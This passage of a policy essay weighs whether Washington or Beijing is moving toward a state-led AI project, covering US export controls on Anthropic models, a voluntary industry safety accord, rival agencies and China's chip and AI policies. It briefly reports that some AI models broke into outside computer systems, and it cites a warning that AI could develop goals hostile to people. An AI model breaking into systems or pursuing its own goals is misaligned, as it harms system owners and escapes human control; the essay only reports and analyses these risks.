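A rough comparison shows how much the threat depends on uncertainty. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, while Anthropic's models were under controls for 18. If lost days were all that mattered, and a refusal otherwise cost nothing, a company should refuse a request like the one OpenAI received unless it thought the chance of controls was above

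12 ÷ 18 ≈ 67 percent

Few companies would take that bet, because nobody could have known that the controls would last only 18 days. If a company expected them to last six months, the break-even chance would fall to about 7 percent.

### The findings on cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption and signature methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model produced the results. The most worrying result is a much faster way for a future quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that this method does not break the American standards, although the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that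 it had assessed the work and remained confident in those standards.

In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant cryptography because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

An AI system that finds new attacks on encryption is at least as plausible a trigger for state control as one that finds software bugs, since banks and armies both depend on encryption. Officials responded publicly by assessing the mathematics, reassuring users and telling them to upgrade. This is weak evidence about what the government will eventually do, because less than a week has passed and anything the NSA did would probably be secret.

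The episode also shows that a model a company keeps for its own researchers may never be reviewed under the June order. The order's 30-day review comes before a company gives a model to outside partners. A company can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but it doesn't have to. Models kept internal would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

### Mobilisation or gatekeeping?

People who expect The Project can point to how fast the government acted. Trump signed the order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and ten days later his administration shut down a commercial product. The equivalent delay was 40 months for the atomic bomb and about four for the Covid vaccines. The administration had come to office promising to leave AI alone, but one model led it to reverse that policy in a single spring. If a model that was better at hacking could cause that, one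 that designed weapons or ran a laboratory by itself might lead the government to intervene far more.

But Roosevelt and the officials behind Warp Speed committed the government to building something and paying for it, whereas in 2026 the government mostly gained a power to delay releases. Of the six measures of state control, only release and secrecy clearly changed. Private investors and customers still pay for the models, and shareholders still own them. The researchers have the same employers, who still decide what to train next. Kessler's bureau has asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. The request is a large increase for a regulator, but it is only about a quarter of one percent of what an effort on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost each year today.

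Anthropic's promises complicate this a little, because the company will now put some of its staff and compute toward priorities it shares with the government. That work is testing and securing models, though, and Anthropic hasn't agreed to let officials choose its research.

Washington is therefore better described as a gatekeeper. Its position resembles that of the regulator that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, except that Boeing's regulator worked under a long-established law with published rules. The frightening demonstration prompted the government to act quickly, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but it moved towards controlling access to the models rather than building them itself.

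Rivalry with China helps explain why Washington stopped there. Trump worried in May that even a voluntary review might make America lose its lead, and Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* warned after the June restrictions that they could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. As long as officials believe private companies are winning the race, fear of China gives them a reason to keep the delays short.

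Gatekeeping could lead to a state-led project if officials decided that a model was too dangerous ever to go on general sale. The developer would lose most of the model's revenue and would either stop building such models or ask the government to pay for them. Officials who agreed to pay would have a strong claim to decide what came next. None of the restrictions in 2026 lasted long enough to raise the question of who would pay, since OpenAI waited less than two weeks and Anthropic less than three.

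## The September 2026 accord and who in Washington is in charge

The Trump administration asked AI companies to police themselves while it kept its own review framework secret. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. The same day he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and on 4 October he announced a task force to coordinate the agencies' work on AI. By then at least eight offices had a part in AI policy, and some of their leaders disagreed with each other.

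### A new official name

Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound "fake". His order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites and reports. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

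The definition of "SI" could matter more than the name. If it covers everything agencies used to call AI, a law about "SI" would apply to a tax office's chatbot as well as to the strongest models.

### What the companies promised

The accord's text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

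1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company who checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

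The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The accord's layers closely resemble the checks on American public companies' accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required companies to report on their financial controls, have an outside auditor test them and put independent directors in charge of the auditor. But the AI accord has no equivalent of the public oversight board that inspects those auditors, or of the prison terms that executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts.

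Trump promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The board would be separate from the committees of directors inside each company. The task force he announced five days later may be the board he meant, although its job is much broader. For now, the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, which was part of what went wrong at Enron.

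The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

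These commitments are modest but specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

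### Why leaders who talk of superintelligence chose a promise

Anyone who thought these companies were about to build the most powerful weapon in history would probably want more than a page of promises from them. Trump gave reporters a practical explanation, saying "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He expected the companies to use the models for good, and the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch anyone who didn't.

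The complexity of the models is a weak argument for self-policing, because the government could respond by hiring more experts. The difficulty of passing a law better explains why the pact is voluntary, since a voluntary pact needed neither a vote in Congress nor a change in Trump's position. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technology had made the principles in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

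The companies had their own reasons to sign. Over the summer, several had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, and OpenAI was facing a class action over one such case. Zuckerberg said the accord would assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, and that it was only a start. The accord also let the companies set most of the standards. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the companies that signed could be helping to write rules they will later have to follow.

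The comparison Trump chose also helps explain the pact. When he announced the task force, he wrote that many people consider Super Intelligence "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". Aschenbrenner's fourth step requires officials to see AI as more like the atomic bomb than the internet. Trump may hold both views, but he was describing a huge economic opportunity, and governments don't usually take such opportunities away from the companies pursuing them.

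In all these explanations, the administration has a single aim. But its members may have wanted different things, and a voluntary pact may have been the most they could agree on.

### Allison's model of how governments decide

The standard account of that possibility comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist. In *Essence of Decision* (1971) he explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The first treats each government as a single person who weighs the options and picks the best. The second looks at large organisations, which mostly do what their routines have prepared them to do. The third, the bureaucratic politics model, looks at the people at the top, who run different organisations and worry about different parts of the problem. Policy comes out of the bargaining among them and may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

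To use the model, one asks who takes part, what each of them wants, and what powers each has. Officials' views often follow from their jobs. In 1962 the military chiefs wanted air strikes, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to favour a naval blockade. Allison also stressed "action channels", the regular procedures through which a government acts. An official who controls the right procedure can win without having the best argument.

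Aschenbrenner's forecast mostly uses the first way of thinking, in which "Washington" sees a threat, draws the obvious conclusion and acts on it. He expects a good deal of dysfunction, but he thinks it will delay the decision rather than change it. Under the bureaucratic politics model, the same alarming evidence could lead Treasury to protect banks, the Pentagon to buy more models and Commerce to restrict exports, without anyone proposing a national laboratory.

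### The offices and their powers

Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, mapped these offices in *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* in June 2026. Trump had just signed his executive order on model reviews and his memorandum on AI in national security. The table combines that map with later developments.

| Office | Main powers or tasks | What limits it |
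|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles | Named in core parts of both documents; the task force reports to her and Trump | Had not usually dealt with AI from day to day |
| National cyber director, Sean Cairncross | Reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order | A few dozen staff, with AI specialists leaving |
| White House science office, Michael Kratsios | Helps plan the computing that security agencies need | Mostly consults and reviews under the June order |
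| Treasury, Scott Bessent | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws; helps run the secret benchmark | New to AI policy |
| Commerce, Howard Lutnick | Controls exports; houses the testing centre, CAISSI | Only a consulting role in the June order |
| Pentagon, Pete Hegseth | Buys models; sets policy on autonomous weapons | Relies on commercial models |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models need review | Must consult other officials first |
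| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps run the benchmark; defends civilian networks | On its third acting director; lost about a third of its staff in a year |
| Department of Energy | Runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers | No task in the June order |

This division of labour reflects which danger happened to come first. Mythos Preview was alarmingly good at hacking, so the offices that deal with computer security and banks took the lead. Horizon points out that few observers would have predicted Treasury's role six months earlier. If the next alarming model were good at designing biological viruses, health officials and the national laboratories would have a strong claim to lead the response, and much of the argument about who does what would start again.

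The Department of Energy is the most likely host for a state-led project, but it has been fairly marginal in the arguments of 2026. The memorandum assigns it work on secure computing facilities and a test range for AI, but the officials competing for influence were mostly trying to control access to models that companies had already built.

### Decisions that pulled in different directions

The clearest conflict came in June. Wiles had reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach to reviewing models, and Trump adopted it in his order of 2 June. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models, using a power that neither the order nor the memorandum mentions. He withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

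Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, written the week after the controls began, describes something less organised than a coordinated plan. Lutnick had been out of favour, partly because sources thought he didn't fully understand what his own department covered, and the clash with Anthropic restored his influence. Within days of cutting off every foreign user of two of the best AI models, he was at the G7 summit discussing how to expand access to advanced models. One can still explain the episode as a plan in which the White House offered a voluntary system and Commerce showed the companies what would happen if they didn't cooperate, and officials have since used it that way.

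Allison's idea of action channels fits the episode. Amazon had taken its complaint about Anthropic to Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for testing AI. His department, Treasury, had no way to stop a model, but Commerce could do so with a letter that other departments didn't have to approve. That may explain why the government used an unusual tool, an export control, to respond to a weakness in a model's safeguards.

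The government had treated Anthropic inconsistently for months before that. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk in March. In April Bessent took his worries about Mythos and the banks to Wiles, who helped to reopen talks with the company. That month, news outlets also reported that the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's own department, was using Mythos. A source at an AI company, who might be expected to favour Bessent, described him to Axios as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth.

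Bessent also quarreled with Cairncross, the cyber director, who believed Treasury had become too involved. Bessent's allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. The substance of the dispute is hard to judge because all the critics were anonymous, but both complaints are what the model predicts when one office moves into another's territory.

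A smaller inconsistency followed the accord. Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse. Five days later he put its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the new task force.

### A testing centre with two masters

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has suffered most from all this. It was formerly CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The four biggest-spending American technology companies together spend $10 million on buildings and equipment roughly every seven minutes.

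CAISSI got a new director in April 2026 and lost him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent agency now also runs the centre on an acting basis. The centre has stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

It is also unclear whom the staff work for. In April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to run the centre jointly with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. By October the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials under those two men, and a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story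 ABC News carried, that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that political staff will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. Either could happen, but funding is a better sign of whether a state-led project is coming, because a government preparing to direct AI development would need a large staff who understood the models as well as the companies do. CAISSI is the closest the civilian government has to such a staff, and for seven months officials have mostly argued about who should supervise it.

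OpenAI and others in the industry have asked the government to give the centre a bigger role. They would rather deal with a civilian agency than have the NSA judge their models. With enough funding, the centre might also clear models faster.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded to the confusion with the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rules on company accounts, from 2017 to 2020, so he is familiar with a system of controls and auditors. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President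 JD Vance and Bessent.

None of these people comes from Commerce, the department that imposed the June controls and houses the testers. The force may have other members, and Kratsios attended the December meeting at which the companies accepted their deadlines. But if Lutnick is not a member, he could again send a letter that the force doesn't expect.

Trump told the force to coordinate the federal effort and to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. That is a reasonable brief for a committee on a technology that affects everyone, but it is very different from the one General Groves had. Clayton also has another very demanding job, overseeing the country's intelligence agencies. Michael, who is also on the force, was defending export controls in October as a way to keep AI companies in line, but by December he was helping to collect voluntary promises from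 them.

### How far the model explains things

Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, made the best-known objection to Allison in a 1972 article, *Are Bureaucracies Important?* He argued that presidents appoint the senior officials, decide whom to listen to and can overrule any of them, so what looks like bargaining may just be a president getting what he wants. This applies strongly to Trump, who cancelled the signing of the first AI security order himself and signed a revised one twelve days later. Some of the reversals of 2026 may have happened because he changed his mind.

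David Sacks also fits the model poorly. He reportedly delayed that order although he had left his White House post and ran no department. Trump listened to him, and Sacks had firm views about regulation that don't follow from any office he held. The model also explains past decisions rather too easily. Almost any decision will suit some official's interests, so finding one who benefited proves little.

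It explains the timing and form of decisions better than their general direction. Trump has consistently wanted American companies to stay ahead of China with few rules, and his officials mostly agree. Within those limits, it mattered a great deal that Commerce had a quick legal tool and Treasury didn't. The objection about coherence is therefore strongest against the sixth of Aschenbrenner's steps, in which the government carries out The Project. One department could shut down a model in an afternoon, but merging the leading laboratories, moving their researchers and paying for them would require most of the offices in the table to cooperate for years.

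### The argument over slowing down

The offices also disagree with each other and with outsiders about what the government should do next. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI that speeds up the building of better AI. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed him.

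Amodei signed the September accord but evidently didn't think it was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law for frontier companies that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

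Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*, a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Big companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small rival can't, and Anthropic would certainly have a lot of influence over how officials understood the risks. But the proposed wait would hurt most the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to read the rule carefully, but doesn't show that the danger is invented.

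The length of the wait matters more to the argument about China. One estimate puts Chinese open models about four months behind the leading ones. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next American model by as much, and Chinese developers didn't wait, it would use up

60 ÷ 120 = 50 percent to 90 ÷ 120 = 75 percent

of that lead. The real cost could be smaller, because people could keep working on the next model without the new one's help. It could also be larger, since each new generation might bring another wait. An official who thinks the lead is vital will find even the lower figure alarming, which is presumably why the employees wanted an international effort.

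Vance favors cooperating with the companies. At the White House event in September, he praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). He has also shown some concern about the danger, since he and Bessent questioned AI executives about security in April, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Sacks will have another chance to shape the debate because he co-chairs the council of outside advisers that Trump has asked for a report on AI's risks. Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, is also a member.

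Neither side in this dispute is asking the government to build AI. Still, Amodei's plan would go further than anything Washington did in 2026, because a power to block training would cover what companies make as well as what they release. Someone in the government would have to approve or reject each risky training run. The NSA, CAISSI and the Department of Energy could all claim that job, and Congress would have to choose between them or create a new body.

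### Wartime Washington was confused too

Defenders of Aschenbrenner can reply that the great mobilisations were also disorganised at first. The Uranium Committee started slowly, but the arms build-up of the 1940s is a better example. In May 1940 Roosevelt set up an advisory commission on defence production with seven members and no chairman. He replaced it in January 1941 with an office that had two heads, William Knudsen from industry and Sidney Hillman from the unions, and in August he placed another board above it. The War Production Board followed in January 1942, and then quarrelled with the Army over how much the economy could produce. Roosevelt did not create the Office of War Mobilization until May 1943. He put James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, in charge of it and let him give binding orders to the other agencies.

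So it took three years to put one person in charge, and by then American factories were producing enormous quantities of weapons. Confusion in 2026 doesn't rule out a state-led project in 2028. If it again took three years, counting from the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, one person would be in charge by April 2029, slightly later than Aschenbrenner predicted for a state-led project. But a shock can speed things up, as when Roosevelt created the War Production Board only 40 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

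The comparison supports Aschenbrenner less on another point. Each of Roosevelt's main reorganisations gave officials more power over industry. In 1940 they advised companies, and by 1942 they controlled what factories made. The changes in Washington since September 2026 have moved staff, created titles and produced voluntary deadlines. The public record shows no new legal powers over the companies and no large new budget.

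Byrnes had a tiny staff, so the prospects of Clayton's task force probably depend less on its size than on whether other officials have to obey it. In September 1942 Groves asked Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign a letter giving the atomic bomb project the highest claim on scarce materials. Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project. An equivalent today would be Clayton stopping Lutnick from issuing an export control letter, or making the Pentagon lift its designation of Anthropic.

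The accord's deadlines may provide an early test. If a company has no auditor by 31 December and the task force alone decides the response, that would suggest Clayton's authority is real. If Commerce threatens export controls while the White House calls the pledges voluntary, little will have changed since June.

Clayton could be effective and still run only a well-organised system of inspections. A state-led project would also need money to train models and a government official to decide their purpose. Some of that spending could be classified, but a sum on the scale of the atomic bomb project would be hard to hide in a budget that Congress has to pass. Trump's next budget request is due on 1 February 2027, although presidents often send theirs late.

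## Whether China is running a state-led AI project

China is running a state-led project to make its own advanced chips. It has no publicly known equivalent for AI models, which private companies build mostly with private money. In 2026, however, Beijing tightened its control over those companies' staff, foreign deals and exports. Aschenbrenner expects fear of China to push Washington into The Project, so his forecast depends on both what China is doing and what Americans believe it is doing.

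### Chips and the whole-nation system

Chinese leaders use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating the country's money, experts and institutions on one strategic technology. Their model is the weapons programme that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Xi Jinping has revived the idea as the "new" whole-nation system, which gives companies and markets a larger role.

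Chips are the best current example. According to Chan's 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the government set out in 2014 to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. A state investment fund known as the Big Fund has since raised about 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan in three rounds, or roughly $95 billion in all. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in further subsidies.

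Chan thinks American policy did more than the 2014 plan to speed up China's effort to make its own chips. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. It also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which print the finest circuits. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese leaders responded by trying to build nearly the whole supply chain at home, an effort Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like".

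Huawei has the leading role. It designs the Ascend AI chips and coordinates a network of factories and toolmakers. It is therefore doing much of what General Groves did for the atomic bomb, though Groves worked for the government and Huawei says its employees own it.

The results so far are mixed. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the market. But export controls had removed much of the competition, and a single Chinese chip is still far weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips together, which uses more electricity. Without ASML's newest machines, Chinese factories have to print each layer in several passes on older ones, which spoils many chips and raises the price of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype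 of such a machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

China's effort to build its own chip industry has also been wasteful. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, planned a chip factory worth about 128 billion yuan and closed in 2021 without selling a chip. A year later anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the head of the Big Fund. That effort is a real state-led project, but twelve years after it began, the country's AI developers still want Nvidia's chips.

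### What AI Plus asks people to do

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. The "plus" stands for whatever people add AI to, such as factories, hospitals or government offices. The policy's targets are for the use of AI devices, agents and applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, interprets the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy, but targets in plans like this are usually too vague to measure. Arcesati regards them as signals to officials and companies about where to put their efforts.

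Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes China's method as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials, university presidents and investors look for ways to act on it, because promotions and profits tend to follow. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, the Party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Nobody in Beijing had told them to do either. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, Groves told DuPont exactly which plant he wanted.

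The current five-year plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the last one, and has a chapter on computing power. Its content on AI development largely repeats AI Plus, often almost word for word, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a special edition of a specialist newsletter. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, drones and networked information.

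China's state funding for AI is modest by American standards. A National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Amazon spends that much on buildings and equipment in about two weeks. The state-owned Bank of China has announced a much larger sum, 1 trillion yuan for everything from chips to applications, but banks normally expect to be repaid. A new $138 billion venture capital fund has robotics as one of its main targets, but it also covers other technologies, and the total includes money that officials hope to attract from local governments and private investors.

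Cities give developers vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. A single voucher in Hangzhou can be worth up to $1.1 million. Since 2022 the central government has run a scheme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which sends computing work from the crowded coast to data centres in provinces with cheap land and power. One of these provinces, Guizhou, has more than fifty data centres, with a total AI capacity equal to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

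### Who pays for the models

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early work from the fund's profits. Alibaba funds its AI work with income from its shopping and cloud businesses. It plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, an average of about twice the size of the national AI fund each year. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also pays for its models out of its own revenue. Moonshot raised venture capital from Alibaba and others.

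Zhipu is closer to the state than the others. It started at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took money from several local government funds and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Even so, its founder, Tang Jie, seems to choose its direction. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that he told staff in an internal letter in July that the company would launch a "Touch High" plan for AGI research. The heads of Zhipu and Moonshot have both said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, which is also the aim of the leading American companies.

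The government has other ways to influence these companies. A state-backed investor owns 1 percent of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and has a seat on its board. Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, so the Chinese government had a formal say over releases almost three years before the US government did. The Chinese assessment mainly checks whether the chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, while the American one tests a model's hacking ability.

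### Controls on people, deals and exports

Since early 2026, Chinese authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, they began telling some AI and chipmaking executives that their spouses and children also need permission to leave the country, even for short trips. Bloomberg reported both measures from unnamed sources, as cited in InternetUA's *China's authorities restrict travel abroad for AI specialists* (2026). On 15 September, China also introduced exit bans for anyone officials consider a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

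Aschenbrenner thought only a government project could restrict researchers like this, but China has restricted private employees without taking over their companies. The restrictions conflict with China's effort to recruit the world's best scientists, a national priority backed by a new visa and generous grants. Few foreign AI researchers have come, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), and news that the government may stop top researchers' families from leaving is unlikely to help.

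Worry about losing talent grew after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. The Chinese government made Meta undo the purchase and then moved to restrict American investment in companies with sensitive technology. It is more flexible about foreign chips. Officials encourage data centres to switch to Chinese chips, and the city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute, compared with 30 percent for foreign compute. But officials still allow some use of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips for advanced work, which Arcesati sees as a way to keep developers working while Huawei catches up.

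On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) lists large models, AI agents and computing clusters among the technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to stop people using AI to write malicious code and attack sensitive systems. The public could comment until 15 November.

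The draft's exceptions are broad. Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not online access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer in Brazil could therefore keep using a Chinese model that runs on a server in China. In June, the US Commerce Department had treated that kind of use as an export when it restricted Anthropic's models.

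A government that considered its best models to be weapons would be unlikely to let companies give them away. But China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports outright. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the banned exports the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information networks. This is a hint that the state has such systems or expects to have them, but it doesn't show how capable they are.

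The six measures of state control give quite different results for chips and for AI models.

| Measure | Advanced chips | The strongest AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The central government | The companies, though policy favours practical uses |
| Who pays | State funds and banks, as well as companies | Mostly companies and their investors, with local subsidies |
| Who owns | A mixture of state and private shareholders | Mostly private shareholders |
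| Who employs the researchers | Companies and state laboratories | Companies, but some leading staff need permission to travel |
| Who decides on release and use | Companies, while officials steer buyers towards Chinese chips | Regulators assess public chatbots, and companies let anyone download many of the models |
| How much is secret | Much of the work on new machines | Little about the open models, but military systems are secret |

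### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

The debate over whether Beijing is aiming for AGI is partly about a phrase in the new five-year plan, which calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the phrase is less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that whoever wrote it probably didn't understand what AGI would mean.

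The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, may not refer to AGI at all. One reply to the post argued that the term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose AI". A general-purpose model can write a letter and read an X-ray without doing either as well as a person. The counterargument was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Five-year plans set the country's top priorities and usually affect which officials win promotion. Both points are fair, but the word "explore" is still not an order to build anything.

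The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips to overcome American export controls. China could have announced a crash programme for general AI in similar terms, but it chose much weaker words.

Most specialists who read these texts conclude that Beijing mainly wants AI to spread through the economy. Chan told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. Sheehan notes that AI Plus does not present AGI as the cause of the changes it promises and pays fairly little attention to frontier models. Sinolytics, a consultancy, says the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal, although it is a goal for several leading companies. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, as saying that China "will not blindly follow trends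 or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to keep Americans calm.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the strongest case for the opposite view. It argues that the Party pursues frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI together because each helps the other. In its account, Beijing and several provinces began building AGI into local programmes in 2020, and AI Plus later turned AGI-linked targets into national ones. Sheehan and Jamestown are both describing AI Plus, but its published targets are about how widely people use AI, which favours Sheehan. The local programmes are better evidence for Jamestown, though local officials have a strong incentive to label projects with a fashionable term.

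Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think Americans may be looking for the wrong kind of project. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI as a shared goal of Chinese companies, institutes and the national government. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* documents state support for "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other machines, which some Chinese scientists consider a better route to AGI than ever larger language models. If they are right, state funding for factory robots also supports progress towards AGI. That makes it very hard to tell whether the government is pursuing AGI or industrial automation, since either goal would lead it to spend heavily on robots.

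Official interest in superintelligence has grown. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation between a commentator and a leading AI safety researcher about why the world is paying attention to it (Peng and Zeng (2026), *Why the world is watching superintelligence*). In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Chinese leaders have evidently heard of the idea of an intelligence explosion by now, but some readers may take the warning as only the journal's own view, and it did not call for AI development to slow down.

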